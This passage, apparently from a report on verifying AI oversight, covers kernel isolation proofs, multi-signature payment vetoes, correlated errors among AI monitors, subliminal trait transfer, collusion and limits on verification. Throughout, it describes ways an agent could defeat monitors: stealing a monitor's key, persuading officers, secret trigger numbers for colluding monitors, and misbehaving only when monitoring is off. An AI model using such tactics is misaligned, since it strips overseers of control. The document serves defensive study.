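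The proof took about 51 person-months, on top of about 25 person-years for the earlier proof about the C code. That is roughly 300 lines of code per person-year. Few companies would pay that much to verify a whole AI system, but they might for a short gateway.

The researchers found no leaks that required them to change the existing code, but they found features that the operator has to restrict. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. A program could therefore learn something about another partition by giving up its own reference and observing what happens. This possibility surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The operator can prevent the leak by keeping a spare copy of each such reference where no program can delete it.

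The result depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware works as the researchers' model describes, and nobody can tamper with it.
- The compiler, which translates the C code for the processor, makes no mistakes.
- The start-up code and 450 lines of lower-level code are correct.
- The computer has one processor, and no device reads or writes memory directly.
- The operator has configured the partitions correctly.

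Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Attestation can show that a machine has loaded this kernel.

The proof doesn't cover timing because its model of the machine doesn't represent time in detail. The researchers knew that seL4 had timing channels. A program can extend its turn on the processor by calling the kernel just before the turn ends, which delays the next partition. Programs also share a cache (a small, fast memory), and one program's use of it can affect another's speed. Murray and colleagues argue that on modern commodity hardware, one can reduce the capacity of such channels but not eliminate them.

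The kernel could close the first channel by refusing calls near the end of each turn, provided someone knows how long the slowest call can take. Klein and colleagues describe an analysis that gives a reliable upper limit on that time. The kernel could also clear the cache between turns or give each partition its own share of the cache, but either slows the computer.

### What the walls contain

The seL4 proof holds whatever the programs inside the partitions do, even if one of them is an agent more capable than its examiners. To get around the isolation, the agent would have to find an assumption that fails, such as correct hardware behavior, or a channel the theorem doesn't cover.

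The proof holds for any programs, so it doesn't show whether a monitor inside a partition judges well. Proving that would require an exact description of what the monitor should do. Researchers were able to write one for the kernel because its job is to manage memory, messages and permissions, but nobody has an exact description of "dangerous action" to compare with a network's weights.

The proof also does not rule out anything the policy allows, and the policy has to let the agent send the monitor its plans, including any misleading arguments in them.

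Large networks run on GPUs, which normally read and write memory directly, but the seL4 proof assumes that no device does this. The company could run the agent and the monitor on other machines and put only the gateway on seL4. The verifier would then have to check that the gateway's machine is the only one connected to the outside world.

### Vetoes enforced by keys

A company can also let an outsider enforce the veto. For example, a bank could agree to make a payment only if at least k of n named holders of secret keys have digitally signed it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a message, but that anyone can check. Some of the holders can be people, including people who work for another organisation.

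Suppose the agent, the monitor and a human officer each hold a key, and the bank requires two of the three signatures for any payment. As long as the keys remain secret and the bank follows the rule, no holder can make a payment alone. If one key is lost, the other two holders can still make payments.

This rule doesn't give the monitor a veto, however, because the agent and the officer can outvote it. Blocking a payment takes refusals from

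n − k + 1

holders, which is two in this case. For the monitor to have a veto of its own, the bank must insist on its signature every time.

The agent has one key and needs one more signature, so it can try both of the other key holders. It might persuade the officer with a plausible invoice. If it manages the machine that stores the monitor's key, it might obtain that key and sign for both itself and the monitor. The bank would then see two valid signatures and couldn't tell that the agent had made both.

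If the agent has an independent 5% chance of winning over or impersonating each of the other holders, the rules compare as follows.

| Holders | Signatures required | Chance that the agent gets a forbidden payment through |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, monitor | Both | 5% |
| Agent, monitor, officer | Any two | 9.75% |
| Agent, monitor, officer | All three | 0.25% |
| Monitor, two officers | Any two | 0.7% |

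Adding the officer under the any-two rule nearly doubles the risk, although it sounds like an extra safeguard. Requiring all three signatures is safest, but one lost key would block every payment. The last arrangement avoids that problem and is still much safer than the first two because the agent has no key.

The agent may also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of persuading an officer, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. The bank could limit how often anyone may resubmit a refused payment.

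The officer's signature should cover the exact payment, and the agent should not control the screen that displays the payment. Otherwise the officer might think they are approving £100 to a supplier while signing a payment of £100,000 to someone else.

A verifier can test much of this from outside. It can send the bank payment orders with too few signatures and confirm that the bank refuses them. It can also inspect where each key is stored and who can access it. Unlike a gateway on the company's own servers, the bank's signature check still works if the company switches off its monitor, as long as the bank requires the monitor's signature and nobody else has the monitor's key.

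The calculation's weakest assumption is independence. If the same argument would persuade both the monitor and the officer, the risk when all three must sign is close to 5%, not 0.25%.

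## Whether separate monitors make separate mistakes

The same argument may mislead two monitors, just as it might mislead the monitor and the officer. Both monitors may approve the same theft even if a company runs them on separate machines with no way to communicate.

Two monitors can make the same mistakes for several reasons. If both learned from the same data, and it contained no example of a theft split into hundreds of tiny payments, neither may recognise one. If the company made both by further training copies of one model, both inherit that model's blind spots. If it penalised both for blocking legitimate work, both may have learned to let doubtful actions through. Some violations are also hard to recognise, so even monitors with none of this in common may miss them.

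### What correlation does to a second monitor

Suppose that each of two monitors misses 5% of violations, and that an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of violations. In general, the rate is

joint miss rate = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each monitor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the monitors miss violations independently, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. If each monitor misses 5% of violations and the correlation is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, which is about ten times the rate for independent monitors. When one monitor misses a violation, the other has about a 53% chance of missing it too.

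| Each monitor's miss rate | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.1 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.050% |

Correlation matters most when the monitors are good. As each monitor's miss rate p shrinks, p² becomes negligible and the rate at which both miss approaches ρp, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second monitor therefore only about halves the misses, even when both monitors are very good.

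Adding more monitors may not help much. In one simple model, all the monitors give the same verdict in a share ρ of cases and judge independently in the rest. With two monitors, this gives the same result as the formula above. With k monitors, the chance that all of them miss is ρp + (1 − ρ)pᵏ. A third monitor then lowers the joint rate from 2.6% to 2.5%, and adding more cannot lower it below 2.5%.

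### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers tried a similar safeguard with ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and railway signalling around Gothenburg used two that turned the signals red if they disagreed. Reliability estimates for such systems usually assumed that the versions failed independently.

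In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

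Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a trusted program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two of those cases, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

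Programs written at different universities still failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case. About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer keeps only a few digits.

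Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that the development methods were too casual, the testing was inadequate and the program was too small to allow real diversity. They also cited their own experiment, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that none of those experiments had tested independence. The UCLA specification also described algorithms in detail, which left programmers less room to differ.

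Counting identical faults was the wrong test, because Knight and Leveson found that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. A verifier who finds that two monitors have very different code or weights therefore hasn't shown that they fail on different actions.

A second experiment provided the best answer to the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, a NASA group that included one of those critics collected the same kind of data from 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that redundancy works well against worn-out hardware, whose failures are generally independent, but that this doesn't mean it will work as well against design faults in software.

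A second version still has some value despite both results. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs that voted failed about a seventeenth as often as single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Researchers have since measured shared errors directly in language models, which are a closer comparison for AI monitors than students writing Pascal in the 1980s. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with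 13% by chance.

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for both factors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An outsider could use the same test to look for an undeclared common ancestor of two monitors. However, the percentages can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses. A monitor reviewing a violation can be wrong only by approving it, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree.

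Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that comes closer:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. The measure corrects for chance because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. For two monitors with equal miss rates that give yes-or-no verdicts on violations, the measure equals ρ.

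Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models with those of models from other developers that had about the same accuracy, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was clearly better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Across the nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the agent it reviews may therefore be lenient about mistakes it would make itself. The results show an association rather than a cause, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

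Two studies from 2026 convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As k grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ and never passes it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same calculation, adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. An error here means disagreement with the majority of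 100 human readers, and some items were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. Their main panel used five small open models, each with two styles of instruction. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three of the leading models of 2026.

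| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: leading and open models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Buying monitors from different companies seems to achieve little with models this accurate. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Google models.

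The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker second monitor could be the better choice. If one monitor misses 8% of violations, adding a second that also misses 8%, with an error correlation of 0.56, leaves a joint miss rate of about 4.8%. Adding one that misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, leaves about 3.6%. These rates come from the models' errors in comparing responses, and nobody in this study tested the models as monitors. A monitor with a 34% error rate would also block a lot of harmless work.

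The causes of the correlation remain unclear. Shared ancestry plays some part. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model, with only the random seed changed, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The evidence that shared incentives contribute is weaker. When Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with the same kind of reward, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Difficulty explained less than one might expect in both studies. In Kohli's, it accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and that of independent judges on the main dataset.

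### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Monitors can also come to share a bias after the company has built them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. Asked later for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the training.

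Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when they started from different ones. Their mathematical explanation is that, if two models share starting weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the one the teacher's weights moved in.

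In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect to a single direction in the models' activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations along this direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations along nearly the same one. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Different models represent the same idea along different directions, which would explain why the transfer works best between closely related models.

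Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of new weights added to a frozen model, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one experiment, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

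Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that traits transferred from teacher to student in a small model even when they trained all the weights. They also found transfer between models with different origins, though it was much weaker, which corrects the view that only models with a common origin can pass on traits. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. With the same model as teacher and student, 97% of runs passed this test, and the typical rise in the animal's probability among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Between two different architectures, 14% passed, with a typical rise of 2.5 points.

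*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports subliminal learning through chemical symbols and computer code as well as numbers, and finds that student models often pick up related preferences too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex traits, including a hidden tendency to cheat, can also pass to student models through unrelated data.

A verifier who reads everything that passes between an agent and its monitor and finds nothing suspicious can't conclude that no bias passed, because the signal may not be in any one message. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often it used each number. In their Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect survived, though someone reading the lists one at a time would have found nothing suspicious.

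But in all these experiments the student was trained on the teacher's output, so they aren't evidence that a monitor with fixed weights picks up an agent's preferences by reading its plans. The danger arises when the company retrains the monitor on records that the agent wrote or labelled. Filtering those records for suspicious content isn't enough. A better check is to train a second copy of the monitor on similar records from a different source and see whether the two copies judge the agent's actions differently.

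### Whether different systems can be kept from colluding

Monitors can make the same mistakes without cooperating. Collusion would be worse, because the monitors could then choose when to fail. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, disputes many writers' assumption that highly capable AI systems would collude against people, making it pointless to use one to check another. He does so in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints part of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*.

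Drexler argues that collusion depends on circumstances that designers control. Collusion is easiest when the systems are few and similar, can communicate freely, interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier if the plan can succeed even when some systems refuse to join. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different knowledge and conflicting objectives, restricting their communication, giving each a single decision with no memory of earlier ones, and making sure that one system's refusal exposes the others.

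He adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. Competing proposals give better answers, varied critics catch more errors, and it is natural to give each system only the information its task requires. An auditor rewarded for finding faults gains little by hiding one, and a system that isn't told who else is checking can't be sure that a dishonest answer will go undetected.

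The argument is persuasive about the direction of these effects, but their size depends on how different the systems are. Suppose that each of ten critics has a 50% chance of going along with a deception. If they decide independently, all ten go along about 0.1% of the time. If they all make the same choice in 39% of cases, a figure borrowed from Kohli's correlation, and decide independently in the rest, the chance rises to about 20%. Errors on reading tests are at best a rough guide to willingness to collude, but the example shows how heavily the argument depends on independence.

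The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that having many agents offers little protection by itself. The case doesn't refute Drexler, though, because those agents had one developer and could communicate, which fits his conditions for collusion better than the arrangement he recommends.

The harder objection is that two monitors may disagree often on the cases an outside verifier tests and still fail together on the one that matters. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority's verdicts become less reliable. A dishonest prover could also easily lower the measured correlation by making each monitor err at random on unimportant actions.

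Drexler's supporters can answer that a verifier need not rely on behaviour alone, because it can also inspect training records, objectives and the information each system receives, if the prover allows it. This evidence is useful, but differences in how systems were made don't guarantee that they make different mistakes. The students at Virginia and Irvine had different teachers, compilers and computers, and their programs still shared some mistakes.

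### Choosing cases and counting them

To measure how often two monitors fail together, a verifier should test them on the same violations. A simple random sample of an agent's work would contain almost none, so the verifier has to plant them. It can list the kinds of violation that matter, such as theft, sabotage and leaks, divide each kind by difficulty and stakes, and test a fixed number from every group. It then weights the results by how common each group is in real use.

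How hard people find a case is a poor guide on its own, because it explained little of the correlation in Kohli's study. The verifier should also sort cases by the monitors' confidence and by features that might fool models in particular, such as unusual formats or instructions hidden in a document. As with other planted tests, several people should write the cases independently.

Ordinary correlation between monitors' misses is easy to measure. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of violations and the verifier plants 1,000. The first monitor will miss about 50. If the second monitor's misses are independent of the first's, it will miss two or three of those 50. If the correlation is 0.5, it will miss about 26 of them.

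A rare coordinated failure is harder to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a share q of cases, a verifier needs about 3 ÷ q independent tests. This is the same rule that limits what a verifier can conclude from a clean record. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together on about one case in 800. Another 200 random tests, as many as each program had passed to be accepted, would have had only a 22% chance of including such a case. The researchers would have needed about 1.5 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing eight programs fail together.

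Testing can't, in practice, confirm that very reliable monitors fail independently. If two monitors each miss one violation in 10,000, independence would predict that both miss one in 100 million. Confirming that rate would take some 300 million test violations. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at the reliability such systems require, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to substitute for experimental evidence.

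Concentrating on one group of violations can reduce the number of tests needed if the verifier guesses correctly where both monitors fail together. Suppose they do so on one violation in 100,000, and only on transfers to new accounts, which make up 1% of violations. The verifier would need about 300,000 tests if it sampled violations at random, but about 3,000 if it tested only those transfers. If it tested only the wrong group, it would find no joint failures however many tests it ran.

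Deliberate coordination can defeat this kind of search because a signal, rather than a type of action, may trigger the failure. If both monitors approve any payment whose reference contains one particular 20-digit number, a verifier trying such numbers at random would need about 3 × 10²⁰ tests.

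## What a less capable verifier can and cannot establish

A random search would fail to find a secret 20-digit trigger, however capable the verifier. A verifier less capable than the system it examines faces other difficulties too, which people often confuse. There may be no procedure that gives the right answer for every system, or such a procedure may exist but take too long to run. The verifier may also be unable to say exactly what it wants to check, a problem that faster computers won't solve. Each difficulty calls for a different remedy, so showing that one of them exists doesn't show that verification is hopeless.

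### Why no procedure works for every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, applies to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, nobody can write a checking program that takes the code of any AI system and, after a finite time, reports correctly whether the system could ever send a payment without its monitor's approval.

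*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) sketches why no checking program can always be right about whether an AI system is safe. Someone could write a system that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the system's own code, and then does the opposite of what it predicts. If the checker reports that the system is safe, the system sends a forbidden payment, and if it reports that the system is unsafe, the system never sends one, so the report is wrong either way.

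This failure has little to do with a gap in capability. A system doesn't need to be very intelligent to run the checker and do the opposite, and a superhuman verifier would fail in the same way.

A verifier has to check only one program, and the developer can write that program to be easy to check. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel covers every sequence of commands, although no procedure could settle the same question for every possible operating system. Melo and colleagues recommend this approach for AI. If a developer starts with components proven to have a property and combines them only in ways that preserve it, every resulting system also has the property, and the number of such systems is unlimited.

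Melo and colleagues also recommend systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so a verifier could in principle try every input and look at every output. But an agent that calls the network repeatedly until it reaches some goal might go on forever, unless a counter forces it to stop after a set number of steps. They also suggest running a judging program on each output and replacing any rejected output with a safe default, much like the gateway in the first section. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

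The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result. A system that always halts may still be dangerous. The guarantee that it halts means only that someone could compute whether it is aligned, given enough time.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that the guarantee covers too little. A verifier can check one finite machine exhaustively, but no single procedure can certify a property across all finite machines, and an AI that rewrites itself might become any of them. He also proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has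 stopped changing what it does.

This is less of a problem for a system with an internal division, because the agent can go on changing while the gateway and the monitor stay fixed. When either needs an update, the company can keep the old version running until someone has checked the new one. Restrictions like these do sacrifice generality or speed, as Gumbau Mezquita says, but a short gateway program seldom needs either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also allows for narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. On its account, the computational limits make a general certificate for open-ended use unlikely, but they don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

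### When checking would take too long

A gateway that reads 30 yes-or-no settings has about a billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. A monitor that reads 1,000 characters of text, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out testing every input here, but nobody could ever finish. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has simple rules but about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to search completely.

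A dishonest developer could also deliberately make checking require a lot of computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters, which are programs outside a model that read its prompts or answers and reject harmful ones. A monitor that can't see inside the agent is a filter. The paper proves five main results, each assuming that some cryptographic tool exists.

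| The filter | What Ball and colleagues prove | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts and runs much faster than the model | For some models, it can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones | Time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve |
| Reads prompts and has any practical amount of computing time | The same, when the model and the attacker share a secret | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
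| Reads prompts and has any practical amount of computing time | The same, when the attacker uses a public key belonging to the model | Public-key encryption |
| Reads prompts and answers, and may run for longer than the model | Under some standards of harm, it can't tell a harmful model's answers from a safe one's | Time-lock puzzles |
| Edits prompts before the model reads them | For some models, harmful requests still work after the editing | A watermark for text that survives the same kinds of edit |

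Ball and colleagues conclude that a developer can't make an AI safe by leaving the intelligence in one system and putting the judgement in a filter outside it.

The theorems establish that such models exist, but not that ordinary models resemble them. Ball and colleagues accept that their models behave in contrived ways, but answer that contrived weaknesses have often become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum programs that had once seemed only theoretical. A well-meaning company is unlikely to produce such a model by accident, but a dishonest prover only needs one to exist, because it can choose which model to build.

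The results on telling prompts apart also assume that innocent prompts are numerous and varied. If a gateway accepts only payments to 50 approved suppliers in ten fixed amounts, a person could review all 500 possible orders. The theorems concern filters outside the network, so they leave open what a verifier could learn from the weights and activations. Even that access has limits, because Goldwasser and other cryptographers showed in 2022 that, under similar assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

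Ball and colleagues apply their results to the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would explain and predict but have no goals and take no actions. One of its jobs would be to act as a guardrail for AI agents. Ball and colleagues object that such a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. Bengio's group acknowledges that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent, but Ball and colleagues then see no reason to use the untrusted agent at all. They also question having one Scientist AI propose experiments and a stronger one check them. The stronger one might miss a dangerous proposal, and if Scientist AIs are trustworthy, it's unclear why a second one is needed.

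The questions about redundancy have fairly good answers. A system that takes no actions can't replace an agent whose job is to act, and even trustworthy systems make mistakes that a second system might catch. The theorem about filters that run much faster than the model also doesn't apply to a guardrail with as much computing power as the agent. But the theorems about shared secrets and public keys still apply, as does the one about answers. To respond to those, a defender of the proposal has to argue that nobody will build an agent like the ones Ball and colleagues constructed. That is plausible for an honest developer, but it doesn't protect a verifier from a dishonest one.

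### How a weak verifier can question a strong prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier should accept the prover's claim if it is true and almost certainly reject it if it is false.

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. With four points, for example, the chain 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and the star 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 both have three lines, but their structures differ because only the star has a point with three lines. Large graphs can be much harder to compare. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to rename 100 points, so the verifier can't try them all.

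Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs have different structures. The verifier can test the claim like this:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new coin toss and new names each time.

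If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always work out the answer. If the graphs are really the same, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so even an infinitely intelligent prover can only guess. Its chance of being right 20 times in a row is

(½)²⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of more than a million in favour of the claim. The verifier can calculate the chance of a false pass without knowing anything about how capable the prover is. With planted violations, that chance was the figure that nobody could establish, because it depended on whether the system recognised the test.

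The verifier has to keep the result of each coin toss secret from the prover. If the prover could discover each result with 90% reliability, it would pass all 20 rounds about 12% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall from over a million to about eight.

Hidden random challenges are useful beyond graphs. Suppose a company claims that two of its monitors judge differently. The verifier can prepare new cases, secretly pick one monitor at random, collect its verdicts, and ask the company which monitor produced them. If the two always gave the same verdicts, the company could only guess. Twenty right answers in a row would be strong evidence that the monitors differ somewhere, though they might differ only on cases that don't matter.

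But components with different structures don't necessarily have opposed interests. Two monitors can differ in every weight and still both yield whenever the planner persists. Suppose the verifier secretly switches a monitor on or off before each of 20 conflicts, and an observer guesses from each outcome whether the monitor was on. If the monitor does nothing, the observer should do no better than chance. But if the planner can detect when the monitor is off, it can misbehave only then, and the observer will be right every time. The test would show that the switch affects the outcome, even though the planner determines how.

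Interactive proofs can handle far more than graphs. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that they can verify the answer to any precisely stated problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this doesn't immediately help with AI safety. The classical protocols need a complete mathematical description of the computation, but whether an action is dangerous may depend on human judgement, which nobody can write out in that form. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers.

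One response is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Debate works with an oracle, but Chen and colleagues point out that it assumes the two AIs are equally able, have the right incentives, and include one that tells the truth. It also requires lying to be harder than exposing a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) adds that the original proposal gave both debaters unlimited computing power, which no real AI has.

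Chen and colleagues try to verify computations with a single prover. No protocol can do this for every computation that uses an oracle, because some results depend on every oracle answer being right. They therefore consider computations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers, ε, is wrong, which lets the verifier check only a sample. In their protocol of this kind that needs the fewest human judgements, the number is proportional to 1 ÷ ε, regardless of how many the whole computation used. That protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. A separate protocol covers oracles with a special algebraic form.

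A few errors barely change a monitor's average score. Suppose a company reports how experts judged 10,000 of the monitor's decisions, and the conclusion would hold even if 1% of the judgements were wrong. If the company falsified more than 1%, asking experts about 300 randomly chosen decisions would reveal it about 95% of the time. But like random recomputation, these spot checks could easily miss a single theft that the monitor approved.

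### When the verifier can't say what to check

The methods so far work best on claims the verifier can state exactly, such as "these graphs differ" or "no payment leaves without this signature". The claim "the monitor would stop anything seriously harmful" isn't exact until someone defines "seriously harmful".

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much it helps to know what to look for. In the experiments, an assistant serves several customers and sometimes gives one customer another's personal data. A monitor reads a single exchange and decides whether there was a leak. If the leaked address looks just like the right one, nobody could tell from that exchange alone. In general, no monitor can do better than

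best accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

The verifier's accuracy here is the average of the share of leaks it catches and the share of clean exchanges it lets through. The total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaks look from clean exchanges, on a scale from 0 (they look the same) to 1 (they never look alike).

At a TV of 0, nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible. At a TV of 1, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100% there, while the models averaged 60.9%. In a further comparison, telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better before they were told to check, but with nine models only a strong relationship would be detectable, and all nine were much less capable than the leading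 models of late 2026.

Some failures that look like a lack of ability happen because the verifier hasn't been told what to check. These are easy to fix if someone can identify the fault in advance and include it in the verifier's instructions. That isn't possible if the system is capable enough to produce faults that no examiner has thought of.

Some leaks between customers of an AI assistant, like interference between programs on a shared computer, show up only when two runs are compared, one with the other customer's data changed and one without. When Xu asked models to imagine the second run, they scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. When the experiment ran the assistant again and gave the models a rule for comparing the answers, they scored 90.0%. To learn what an agent would do without its monitor, a verifier should likewise run it without the monitor rather than ask another AI to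 predict the result.

Even with both runs available, the verifier has to decide which differences matter. Comparing only the requested item caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but just 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges, because the assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice.

Not knowing what to check is more serious when several safeguards depend on the same understanding. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares a hypothetical superintelligent AI that has a limited role in government with institutions that people already oversee, such as central banks. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its officials, compare inflation with the target, and replace the people in charge. If one of these checks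 is weak, the others still work.

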